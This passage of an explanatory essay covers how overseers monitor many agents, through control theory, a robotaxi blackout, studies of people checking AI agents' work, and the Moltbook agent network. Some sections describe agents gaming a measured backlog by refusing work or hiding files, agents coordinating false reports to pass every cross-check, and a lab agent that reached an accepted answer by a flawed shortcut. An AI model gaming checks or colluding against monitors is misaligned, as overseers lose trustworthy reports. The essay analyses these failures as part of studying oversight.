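A supervisor may not need to know every backlog. Functional observability is the weaker property that the measurements determine some chosen part of the state, called the target. To test for it, we write the target as one or more rows, *F*, and add them to the stack from Kalman's test. If the rank does not rise, the target is a combination of quantities the measurements already determine. When the supervisor measures *x*₂, the rank is 2. Adding (1, 0, 0), the row for *x*₁, leaves the rank at 2, so the supervisor can work out *x*₁. Adding (0, 0, 1), the row for *x*₃, raises it to 3, so *x*₃ remains unknown.

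These rank calculations become slow and numerically unreliable in large networks. *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks* (Montanari, Duan and colleagues, 2022) replaces them with a condition on the map of influences. If each target variable affects its own later values, the targets can be estimated when every one of them has a path of influence leading to some sensor. This result holds for nearly all strengths of those influences, so a person can check the condition without knowing the strengths exactly.

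Determining only part of a system can require far fewer measurements. In the chemical reaction networks that Montanari and colleagues examined, determining the state of the whole network required measuring 8 to 16 per cent of the substances. When they targeted only 1 per cent of the substances, measuring 0.17 to 0.24 per cent was enough.

They also tested the method on a simulated power grid with 54 generators and 64 points of consumption. They placed 18 sensors at random and had an attacker replace one sensor's readings with a copy of a neighbour's. To detect this, they built 100 estimators for the suspect reading, each using a different half of the sensors, and compared the estimates with the reported value. After about a quarter of a second, the differences were clearly larger under attack than in normal operation. Estimating only one reading also made the estimators up to a hundred times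 faster to design than ones that reconstruct the whole grid.

This is a good example of monitoring with a partial model, because the estimators work without identifying the attacker or reconstructing the whole grid. However, they depend on accurate equations for how electricity flows. Montanari and colleagues derived them from a simplified version of those equations that is valid near the grid's normal operating point. A disturbance large enough to move the grid to a different operating point would require new estimators. No comparable equations exist for a population of AI agents, so detection there is unlikely to be as fast.

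### Why an observable system can still be hard to estimate

The rank test gives a yes or no answer, but estimates vary in accuracy. In the document example, the formula for the first backlog, using readings of *x*₃, is 4 × (day 2) − 4 × (day 1) + (day 0). If each reading can be wrong by one hour, the estimate can be wrong by nine hours. Each extra agent in the chain can triple the error. With ten agents and the minimum of ten readings, the estimate could be wrong by 3⁹, or 19,683, hours, even though the system passes the test.

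Engineers have ways to grade observability. *Structural, Dynamical and Symbolic Observability* (Aguirre, Portes and Letellier, 2018) describes a score between 0 and 1 that is low when some differences in the state barely affect the measurements. The paper applies it to the Rössler system, a set of three equations that can produce chaos. The score is 0.133 when *y* is the measured variable, 0.022 when it is *x* and 0.006 when it is *z*. When *z* is close to zero, its recent behaviour contains very little information about *x* and *y*.

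In *State observation and sensor selection for nonlinear networks*, Haber, Molnar and Motter (2017) found similar differences in simulated networks. In one experiment, they connected two masses with springs and tried to recover both masses' starting positions and velocities by watching only one of them. Watching either mass worked when the forces were linear, meaning proportional to displacement, but only watching the smaller mass worked when the forces were nonlinear. With four masses, they had to watch at least two. The best pair depended on the weights and spring strengths even when the connections were the same, so a map of which masses affect which would not have been enough to choose the pair.

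They also studied the chemistry of burning hydrogen, which involves nine substances, and natural gas, which involves 53. In the simulations, the error and the computing time both rose sharply when only a small fraction of the substances had sensors. An earlier method, based only on the map of influences, implies instead that one sensor in the main group of interacting substances is enough. Longer records reduced the error up to a point but took more computing. The simulations left out measurement noise, which would have made the problem worse.

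For a population of software agents, these results weaken the case for watching a few public outputs and inferring the rest. Even if the outputs determine the internal state in principle, small errors may make the inference useless. Adding a sensor close to the quantity of interest may take less effort than measuring a more distant quantity more accurately.

### The law of requisite variety

Knowing a system's state is useful to an overseer only if the overseer can do something about it. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a limit on this in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. His law of requisite variety compares the number of different disturbances a regulator faces with the number of different responses it has. Suppose there are four disturbances and two responses, and each combination leads to one of four outcomes:

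| Disturbance | Outcome of response 1 | Outcome of response 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | b |
| 2 | b | a |
| 3 | c | d |
| 4 | d | c |

A regulator that sees the disturbance before acting can get outcome a in the first two cases and outcome c in the others, but it cannot get the same outcome in all four. In general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses. Ashby summarized this by saying that only variety can destroy variety. With 10 responses to 1,000 kinds of fault, a regulator will get at least 100 different outcomes.

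The law allows some overseers to be simpler than the system they oversee. Its calculation assumes that, under any one response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes, as in each column of the table. But some responses, such as the five-second pause in E-mini trading, make many disturbances end the same way. A halt of this kind also stops useful activity. The law constrains an overseer more tightly when they want to correct each fault while everything else keeps running.

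### What the good regulator theorem proves

In 1970 Ashby and the engineer Roger Conant published *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. The paper's theorem is much narrower than its title, which suggests that nobody can control a system without understanding it. In the theorem, the system's states occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator sees the state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A good regulator makes the outcomes vary as little as possible. Conant and Ashby measured this variation by entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

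Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest of the best regulators always takes the same action in the same state. If a regulator varies its action in some state and the actions lead to different outcomes, it could make the outcomes more uniform by always producing whichever of them is already more common overall. If the actions lead to the same outcome, varying them only adds complication. Conant and Ashby called the resulting rule, which assigns one action to each state, a model of the system.

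A model in this sense can be very crude and doesn't have to simulate anything. For the table above, the rule "use response 1 for disturbances 1 and 3, and response 2 for the others" is a model, and so is a thermostat's rule for turning the heating on and off. If one action leads to the same outcome in every state, the best simple regulator always takes that action and doesn't need to distinguish between the states.

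The theorem also doesn't imply that someone with an accurate model can control a system, since they may have no effective action to take. A regulator can count as good under the theorem without producing good outcomes, because one that reliably causes the same disaster has an outcome entropy of zero. The theorem also doesn't address the problem of observability, because its regulator sees the system's state. It supports the modest claim that an overseer's actions should depend on whatever differences in the system affect the outcome, but it doesn't show that overseers need full mastery, or that an AI system that controls something well must contain a detailed picture of it.

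### Agents that change their rules or react to being measured

These methods can still work when agents learn. In Galla and Farmer's model, the players constantly change their strategies, but the rule for changing them stays the same, so an analyst can treat the strategies as part of the system's state. The methods become harder to apply when the agents also change that rule, or when nobody outside the system knows it.

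Suppose the second agent in the document chain starts passing on a quarter of its backlog each day instead of half. The supervisor doesn't know this and still measures only the third backlog, which is 20, 20 and 27.5 hours on the first three days. The old formulas give starting backlogs of 50 hours for the first agent and 20 for the second, but the true figures are 80 and 40. The supervisor can't detect the mistake from the three readings, because the old rules can be made to fit any three numbers.

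A fourth reading would help. Under the old rules, the third backlog should be about 28.8 hours on day 3, but it is 31.9. The supervisor would then know that something had changed, but not what. This is why readings beyond the minimum are valuable, as they were on the simulated power grid, where estimates from different sensors could be checked against one another. The supervisor would still have to work out the new rule, and might not finish before the agents changed it again.

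Forecasts based on a pattern may still hold after some changes in agents' rules. If agents adopt new strategies but keep long memories and unrelated payoffs, Galla and Farmer's model still implies that their play is unlikely to settle. A forecast of next week's prices, however, would need a new estimate of λ and new equations. New behaviour may also add disturbances that an overseer's fixed list of responses was never meant to handle, which would make Ashby's limit harder to meet.

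Agents that react to measurement cause a further problem, because the rank test assumes that a sensor does not affect the system it reads. If the third agent has a target for its backlog, it might meet the target by refusing work or by moving files to a folder that nobody measures. The reading would then depend on the agent's response to monitoring as much as on the flow of documents. Conant and Ashby's theorem has the same problem, because it assumes that the states occur with fixed probabilities, and agents that anticipate an overseer's actions can change those probabilities.

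Extra sensors are less useful against agents that coordinate their reports. On the simulated grid, the false readings stood out because the other sensors were still reporting correctly. If the same agents supplied all the readings, they could make up a set that matched the supervisor's equations and passed every cross-check. To detect this, the supervisor would need at least one measurement the agents could not alter, such as a count of finished documents made by the people who receive them.

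## People supervising many agents: the San Francisco robotaxi blackout and studies of attention

The supervisor in the document example had only three agents to follow and as much time as necessary for the arithmetic. People who supervise driverless taxis may be responsible for hundreds or thousands of them, and a car that needs help may stay stopped in the road until somebody answers. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's robotaxis sent questions to the company's remote staff faster than they could answer. More staff would have shortened the wait, but studies from 2026 suggest that people often miss an agent's mistakes even when they have time to look.

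### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo (2026) described the events in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it can safely proceed, and waits for the answer.

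Some traffic lights were already out at noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. Waymo began bringing cars back to its depots, but only because some of its own buildings had lost power. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above their usual level and the staff fell behind. Some cars waited at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. and started parking the cars or calling them back. It resumed service in most areas the next day.

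According to Waymo's 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights on the day of the blackout. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and said after the blackout that it was adapting them to the size of its fleet.

The commission counts a "stoppage event" when a car is stopped for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help. Waymo's cars had 1,593 of these in the affected area. More than 96 per cent ended with the car driving on by itself, and in the others somebody had to retrieve it. Only 829 cars had been in the area, so some must have stopped more than once, although KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), both describe more than 1,500 stalled cars.

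Waymo also said that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. It added in a footnote that, in some cases, only an expert review of the stop can establish for certain whether the car needed remote help. Even with logs of its entire fleet, the company could not readily say how many of the stops were necessary. Outsiders had less information. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo kept the number of stops confidential at a conference on 9 January. The company disclosed the number three weeks later.

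The delays also affected the emergency services. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and that one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. SFCTA reports that at least three cars hindered emergency crews. An ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one at the substation. In its filing, Waymo mentioned only two cases in which first responders had moved its cars themselves, and declined to speculate about their wider experience.

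### Supervision by exception

In supervision by exception, a person attends to an agent only when it requests help or sets off an alarm. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes such an arrangement. Remote staff answer particular requests for information but do not continuously watch any car, and the car's software can use or reject their advice. On 17 February 2026, about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or roughly one person for every 43 cars.

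This works well when the cars need help at different times. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs help 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. On average 30 cars need help at once, with a standard deviation of about 5.5, so demand would almost never reach 70. But if a single event makes a tenth of the fleet need help at once, the 70 staff face 300 requests. If such events are rare, they hardly change the average demand over a year, so a company that planned its staffing from the average would see no reason to hire more people.

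Cars that run the same software are likely to become uncertain in the same situations. Human taxi drivers can also make mistakes at dark junctions, but each one decides without waiting for a shared team of advisers. Waymo's precaution therefore made its cars depend on one another, even though they didn't need information from each other.

Answering requests one at a time can also fail to clear a blockage, even if every answer is right. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. Somebody might have to move particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car as independent.

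Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the episode an "operational management failure".

### How long a car waits when all the staff are busy

A short calculation shows how quickly this arrangement can break down. Suppose *N* cars keep needing confirmation from *c* staff, and a worker spends time *S* on each request. After each answer, a car drives for time *T* before it sends another request, then waits for time *R* until a worker has finished dealing with it.

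Each car sends one request every *T* + *R* seconds, so together the cars send *N*/(*T* + *R*) requests per second. When all the staff are busy, they complete *c*/*S* requests per second. The queue stops growing when these rates are equal:

*N*/(*T* + *R*) = *c*/*S*, so *R* = *NS*/*c* − *T*

Waymo has not published how long a request takes to handle or how long a car drives between requests. If these times are 30 seconds and 180 seconds, then with 829 cars and 70 staff the response time is 829 × 30/70 − 180, or about 175 seconds. Halving the staff to 35 roughly triples the response time, to about 530 seconds.

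The 829 cars were not all in the area at once, and the 70 staff are Waymo's worldwide figure for two months later, when they were also serving other cities. The table therefore includes a smaller number of cars as well as a smaller number of staff:

| Cars needing confirmation | Staff available | Response time | Share of cars waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 829 | 70 | 175 seconds | 49 per cent |
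| 829 | 35 | 530 seconds | 75 per cent |
| 400 | 70 | 30 seconds | 14 per cent |
| 400 | 35 | 163 seconds | 48 per cent |

The formula applies only when all the staff are constantly busy. With 400 cars and 70 staff they are not, so a car waits only the 30 seconds that handling takes, plus any brief queue that arises by chance. Under these assumptions, 70 people can keep up with 490 cars. Each car beyond that adds 0.43 seconds to every car's wait, so the service can seem to work well until shortly before the waits become unacceptable.

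Waymo's filing lets us check the first row. Seventy staff who each take 30 seconds per request would complete 7,700 requests in the 55 minutes between 5 p.m. and the suspension of the service, and most of those cars would have waited more than two minutes. Waymo counted only 1,593 stops that long in eleven hours, from all causes. Either the staff were working at full capacity for only part of the 55 minutes, or there were fewer than 70 of them, or they took longer than 30 seconds per request. The calculation is therefore a partial model of how such queues behave, not a reconstruction of that evening.

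By this calculation, Waymo would need 119 staff to keep up with 829 cars, but the original 70 would be enough if the cars drove for twice as long between requests. The calculation omits that a car waiting in a junction can block others and cause them to ask for help too, which could make things worse.

Outsiders can't replace the assumptions with real figures. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Amazon's Zoox, about their remote staff. All seven refused to disclose how often the staff intervene, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. A regulator would need that figure, broken down by time and place, to judge whether a company could cope with another blackout.

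The senator's report also criticises Waymo for employing half of its remote staff overseas, because signals take longer to reach them. The delay is usually 250 milliseconds one way, compared with 150 for staff in the United States. That difference could matter when a worker gives advice about something moving, but it is negligible compared with a queue of several minutes. At a city hearing on 2 March, a Waymo director said that the location of the staff had not affected the outage. This is plausible, but the number of staff is harder to rule out as a factor. The director said that Waymo could add remote staff as demand rose, but a colleague could not say how many people it had added to handle surges.

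### What Waymo changed, and the next surprises

Waymo has since added a simple form of monitoring, an alert that responds to a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. This makes *T* longer, so it may be more efficient than hiring, provided that the cars judge the junctions correctly without help.

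Suspending the service earlier might have avoided much of the trouble, because lights had been out for five hours before the queue formed. As with a pause in trading, nobody needs to know exactly what is wrong to suspend the service. But unlike a halted market, which traders can leave alone for a few seconds, a stopped car still occupies the road. Waymo had to park its cars out of the way or bring them back to depots in waves, and both take time and road space.

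These repairs mostly deal with power cuts, and the next common problem may be different. In May 2026 a storm in Atlanta flooded roads before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood advisory, one of the inputs to Waymo's weather monitoring. AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports that one car needed recovery and the storm temporarily delayed "a handful" of others. Waymo had recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles earlier that month because they might drive into standing water, and had already put some precautions in place. The company did not answer a question about flooding from other causes, such as a burst water main.

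Waymo recalled its cars again in November 2026 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic by hand (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Police had directed traffic at some junctions during the San Francisco blackout, so a car that hesitates less at junctions where the traffic lights are out must also recognise when an officer is telling it to stop.

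Some proposals would prepare for surprises without specifying them in advance. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the engineer Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for federal rules requiring backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Koopman wanted regulators to demand proof that companies could handle an earthquake. From July 2026, a California law requires operators to let first responders reach a person by phone within 30 seconds. In its filing, Waymo opposed a required response time for passenger support, arguing that staffing needs will vary as fleets grow and the cars learn to solve more problems alone.

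Remote workers can answer quickly and still be wrong. The senator's report cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. All seven companies had claimed that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The reason for the worker's mistake is unclear, but the case raises the question of how well people judge what an agent shows them, even when no other requests are waiting.

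### An experiment on catching an agent's mistakes

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, October 2026) reported an experiment with 36 people who used an AI agent to write computer code. Each participant completed six short programming tasks in Python. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect that made the automatic checks fail and produced a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Participants had to pass the checks before moving on, but were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functions.

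Participants completed two rounds of tasks, each with one task of every kind. In the first round, they repaired 10 of the 36 silent defects (27.8 per cent). They then saw how their first three solutions had performed, and in the second round they repaired 18 of 35 (51.4 per cent).

In 34 of the 43 tasks where a silent defect remained, the participant still rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Seeing the first round's results barely lowered participants' confidence. Across all the silent-defect tasks, whether or not the defect was repaired, it averaged 4.17 in the first round and 4.09 in the second.

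Failure to check at all was rare. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt to examine the code had got:

| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the compulsory one | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 |
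| Repaired it by any route | 10 | 18 |

One task involved adding up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A test with a $20 charge and a $20 refund would reveal the error, because the balance should be zero, whereas rerunning the supplied example or testing cancelled charges might not. Many participants were active but never ran a test that would reveal the error in their task, and in five tasks people produced evidence of the error but misread it.

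Beginners repaired 16.7 per cent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents was not associated with better results. The effect of an obvious failure seemed to fade quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues treat this as suggestive because only six people had a correct task in between.

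A company would have trouble measuring from outside whether its supervisors were paying attention. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably distinguish participants who found defects from those who missed them. The participants who found defects spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, so software that rewards constant activity could reward the wrong people.

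Tasks in which participants recognised the silent defect also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes compared with 5.8 minutes when they missed it. At the slower pace, a person could complete about 44 tasks in an eight-hour day. This is the same capacity problem as in the blackout, with *S* measured in minutes instead of seconds. A supervisor under pressure could easily shorten *S* by checking less.

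The percentages depend heavily on the tasks, since participants repaired one silent defect 75 per cent of the time and another 8 per cent of the time. The experiment used small programs with deliberately inserted errors. Four of each participant's six tasks began with faulty code, which is probably a higher proportion than most people encounter at work. People may check less carefully when errors are rarer, but in real projects they may also know the code better and have more at stake.

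### How people oversee agents at work

Interviews give a better picture of ordinary practice. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. They found four kinds of oversight:

- Before giving an agent a task, developers restrict what it can do, for instance by listing files it may never delete.
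- They draft a plan with the agent and split large jobs into small ones.
- They watch the agent while it works and interrupt it if necessary.
- They review and correct the result.

Developers rarely watched agents at work, and most never looked at an agent's stated reasoning unprompted. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the developers didn't need to, because they had already divided the work into pieces small enough to check afterwards. When something went wrong, they often noticed an indirect sign, such as an unusually long running time. Correcting an agent halfway through was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

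When developers reviewed code afterwards, they found it harder to understand because they had not written it, and each time an agent fixed one fault, they felt they had to reread everything in case the fix had changed something else. Some therefore relied on the agent's plan as an accurate guide to what it had done. Others reviewed more carefully when the stakes were higher. One developer approved every line of code that would become part of a larger system, while another let agents "run wild" on prototypes.

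Twelve of the 17 developers worked for Microsoft, as the researchers did, and all 17 already used agents regularly. The interviews are also more than a year old. Splitting work into small pieces is a sensible way to limit what a person has to check, but it becomes less practical if the agents are meant to complete long jobs alone.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), written for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Passi also worked on the developer study, so the two studies are not independent. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they know enough about a system, can observe enough of what it does and have enough control over it.

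In one of the laboratory's tests, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The correct method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but the agent used data from only one fly. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the shortcut, which could fail badly on another set of flies, only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

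In another example, an agent had to identify when a fly's legs were on the ground and when they were swinging forward. The lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If the lines did not alternate, he could see at a glance that something had gone wrong earlier in the analysis, without following the agent's steps. But the check was only partial, because if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame, as can happen when data moves between two programming languages, the lines would still alternate and the plot would look plausible.

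Passi and Singh also cite a test in which five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two city names, and the agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words to reach it. At 240 words a minute, a person would need half an hour to read the messages. Investigators of larger incidents have used AI analysts to read such records.

These studies mostly concern people with one agent or a few, and none tested anyone responsible for 43 cars or 1,000 programs. People probably wouldn't inspect each agent more carefully if they had more of them, but supervisors of a large group can use information that a single agent doesn't provide. For example, several hundred requests about dark traffic lights within ten minutes suggest a power cut, which would be hard to infer from one request.

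### Skilled coping and the loss of practice

Laurynas Adomaitis, an AI researcher at the Swedish institute RISE, argues that people can control a process without inspecting all of it. He draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's idea of absorbed coping, the ability to act skilfully without first analysing every detail. An experienced project manager can't know everything about a complex project, but can often sense when it has begun to go wrong. This ability is close to attentiveness, since both depend on long familiarity with what is normal.

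Adomaitis gives a practical reason not to check everything. In one experiment, a group of agents worked on a large software product for two weeks with little human involvement. The agents fell into repetitive loops when every result had to be perfect before the next step could begin. They made progress only after they were allowed to continue with imperfect code and repair it later. A supervisor who insists on approving every step could cause similar delays, as Waymo's confirmation requests did.

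Adomaitis doesn't think coping is enough. His colleague Sverker Janson sometimes has seven agents running in separate text windows, which Adomaitis calls a remarkably poor way to supervise them because it hides how far each has got and how the agents' decisions affect each other's work. He wants control rooms that show people where they need to look, and compares them to strategy games in which a player directs many units without controlling each one constantly. Such a display would have to contain a partial model of the system, so it could also hide whatever its designers hadn't thought to include.

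The experiment with 36 programmers gives this view some support. More skilled people found more defects, and participants who rated their own checking as more thorough than usual were more likely to have found one. But their confidence in the final result was unreliable. A project manager's sense that things are going well may be equally unreliable unless the manager regularly finds out when it was wrong. The improvement in the second round may have come partly from that kind of feedback, although the participants also had more practice by then.

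Automation tends to take away practice. According to Dissanayake and colleagues, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" (1983) that automating routine work turns people into supervisors while reducing the experience they need to intervene when the automation fails. One of the people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed felt that their programming skills were "getting rusty" because AI now wrote all their code. If coping depends on skills that people acquired by doing the work, today's supervisors may be better at it than the next generation.

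Remote staff at a robotaxi company face a version of this problem, since answering ordinary requests gives them little practice with a citywide failure. A company can partly make up for this lack of practice with drills, or by hiring people who learned their skills elsewhere. Waymo said in its filing that its round-the-clock incident managers now have more than 100 years of combined experience in public safety. They may recognise a developing emergency sooner than someone who has only answered requests from cars, but only if they are watching the number of requests across the whole city.

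## Moltbook and the problem of telling who is acting

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents that opened in the last week of January 2026. Agents publish posts, comment, vote and form topic communities called submolts, much as people do on the discussion site Reddit. People are meant only to watch. Waymo's remote staff know that a request for help comes from a car, but Moltbook's readers could not be sure that a post came from an agent, because a person could be behind any of them.

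Agents reach the site through OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs an AI agent on its owner's computer. The owner installs a file of instructions from Moltbook and confirms ownership by email and with a post on X. A scheduler called the heartbeat wakes the agent at set intervals to download a checklist from Moltbook and work through it. The agent reads the feed and may comment or post. The owner can also write a file describing the agent's personality and give the agent direct instructions at any time.

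### Religion, manifestos and an open database

Within days, posts on Moltbook had announced a religion called Crustafarianism, claimed consciousness, declared humanity obsolete and discussed a secret language. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026) recounts these claims and the discoveries that soon undermined them. The security company Wiz found that anyone could read the site's database, which showed about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. The news site 404 Media found that people could use the exposed system to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook.

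These discoveries showed that people could fake posts, but not how often they had done so. A post founding a religion could have come about in at least five ways:

- The agent produced it during a scheduled check, with no special instruction.
- The owner's personality file described the agent as a prophet.
- The owner told the agent that afternoon to found a religion.
- The agent was following one of Moltbook's own suggestions, such as starting a discussion about "AI/agent life".
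- A person wrote the text and sent it through the agent's account.

All five leave the same public trace, which is a name, a time and some text. Wikipedia's bots were easier to interpret because their operators had publicly described each task beforehand.

### Timing as a sign of human control

Li looked for evidence in the timing of posts. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while an owner who prompts it at odd moments should make the intervals uneven. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their average. Four intervals of 4 hours give 0, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give 1.3.

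The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 accounts, from the launch to 10 February. Only 9,838 accounts had the five posts the calculation requires. Li classified 15.3 per cent of these as autonomous, with a coefficient below 0.5, and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced, with a coefficient above 1. The other 29.9 per cent fell in between. Of all accounts, only 2.7 per cent counted as autonomous and 9.6 per cent as human-influenced, so the method left most of them unclassified.

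Li then searched for the first post on each of six themes that had attracted attention, and compared how common each theme was before and after a security breach forced the site offline on 31 January:

| Theme | Timing of the first account | Fall in the theme's share after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Human-seeded |
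| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Human-seeded |
| "My human" | Unclassified | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret language | Unclassified | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

Li concludes that people had driven most of these episodes, and stresses that none began with a clearly autonomous account. The second point is weak evidence for the conclusion, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the six first accounts. So few of the 9,838 accounts are autonomous that four picked at random would have a 51 per cent chance of including none.

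The falls after the shutdown are also hard to interpret. Li treats a fall of more than half as a sign that a theme had depended on people. But the phrase "my human", which Li attributes to Moltbook's instructions, fell further than three of the themes in the human-seeded group. News coverage may also have shifted to other topics, and a large increase in other posts would reduce a theme's share even if nobody stopped writing about it.

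### How well the timing method holds up

Li compared the timing classes with two other signs of human involvement, which were promotional or task-like wording and the characteristics of the owner's X account. Neither was associated with timing. Li interprets this as evidence that the signs measure different things. That is possible, but the lack of association leaves the shutdown as the main test of the method.

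When the site came back, every agent's owner had to set up a new access token. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Li takes this as confirmation that people were actively running the irregular accounts. But regular accounts needed their owners too, so a quick return shows that an owner was attentive, not that the owner was choosing what to post. Elsewhere, Li gives the opposite order, explaining a high autonomous share after the restart by saying that scheduled agents came back before human operators did.

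The dates are doubtful as well. Li describes an outage of about 44 hours, but the stated times, 17:35 on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are 68 hours apart. A 44-hour outage would have ended on 2 February. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Ming Li, Xirui Li and Tianyi Zhou, 2026) reports 163,976 interactions on Moltbook on 2 February and has no entry for 1 February. The site had therefore probably been running for about a day when the six-hour window began.

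A more basic problem is that a fully autonomous agent can post at irregular intervals, because the checklist lets it skip posting. If it posts at each check with probability *p*, the coefficient of variation of those intervals is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its checks has a coefficient of 0.71 and counts as ambiguous. To count as autonomous, it would have to post at more than three-quarters of them.

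The outage could distort the result even more. Suppose an agent posts exactly every four hours for two days, goes silent for the 44-hour outage, then resumes the same schedule for two more days. Its coefficient would be 1.4, so it would count as human-influenced. Li's stated method removes intervals shorter than a second but does not mention removing the outage. The autonomous share was lowest, at 9.2 per cent, in the three-day windows around the outage, which is what this error would produce.

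Moltbook also changed the heartbeat during the study. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), it went from every four hours to every 30 minutes on 5 February. An agent that posted at every check for two days under each setting would have a coefficient of variation of about 1.2, again with no human involvement.

The method can also err in the other direction. A person can schedule prompts at even intervals, as Li acknowledges, and an agent that posts regularly may be repeating views its owner wrote into its personality file. At best, timing indicates what triggered a post, not who chose the subject or wrote the words. Li had no accounts of known origin to test the method on, and adds in an author's note that the study took less than three weeks, relied heavily on AI tools and may contain errors. Scepticism about the viral posts is still reasonable,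 but the open database and the fake screenshots are better grounds for it than the percentages.

### Scripts, owners and crowds

Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, took irregular timing as a sign of automation. Among accounts still active near the end of their data, they examined the 100 with the most posts and comments. Ninety-nine were irregular, typically because they acted in rapid bursts and then paused. One account had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. The researchers reasoned that no person types that fast.

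These interpretations are compatible if a person starts a script whenever they feel like it, since the person then chooses when the automated bursts happen. The categories "autonomous" and "human" therefore poorly describe much of what happened on Moltbook.

Timing gives stronger evidence when it links accounts to one another. In Li's early data, four accounts wrote 32.4 per cent of all comments and posted nearly all of theirs on 5 February. On 877 posts, two or more of the four commented, with a median gap of 12 seconds, which would be unlikely if the agents were independent. Li infers that one person controlled all four, but concedes that there might have been several operators, because the four accounts' comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts.

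Linking agents to different X accounts does not prove that they have different owners, because one person can open many accounts. Zerhoudi and colleagues concluded from public profiles that there were no bot farms, having found 106,916 X accounts linked to agents, 99.99 per cent of which had exactly one agent. Most of these accounts had no followers, and 71 per cent had neither a picture nor a description, as one would expect if somebody had opened them just to register agents, or if their owners rarely used X. Li found that 31 per cent of the agents in the early data belonged to groups with nearly identical names, including 167 called "coalition_node" with different endings.

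### Why studies of the same network disagree

Researchers who studied Moltbook without trying to separate agents from people also reached conflicting conclusions. Part of the reason is that the site changed from week to week. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, studied only its first three and a half days, while Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, combined ten public datasets covering its first month. Reciprocity here is the share of links between agents that run in both directions:

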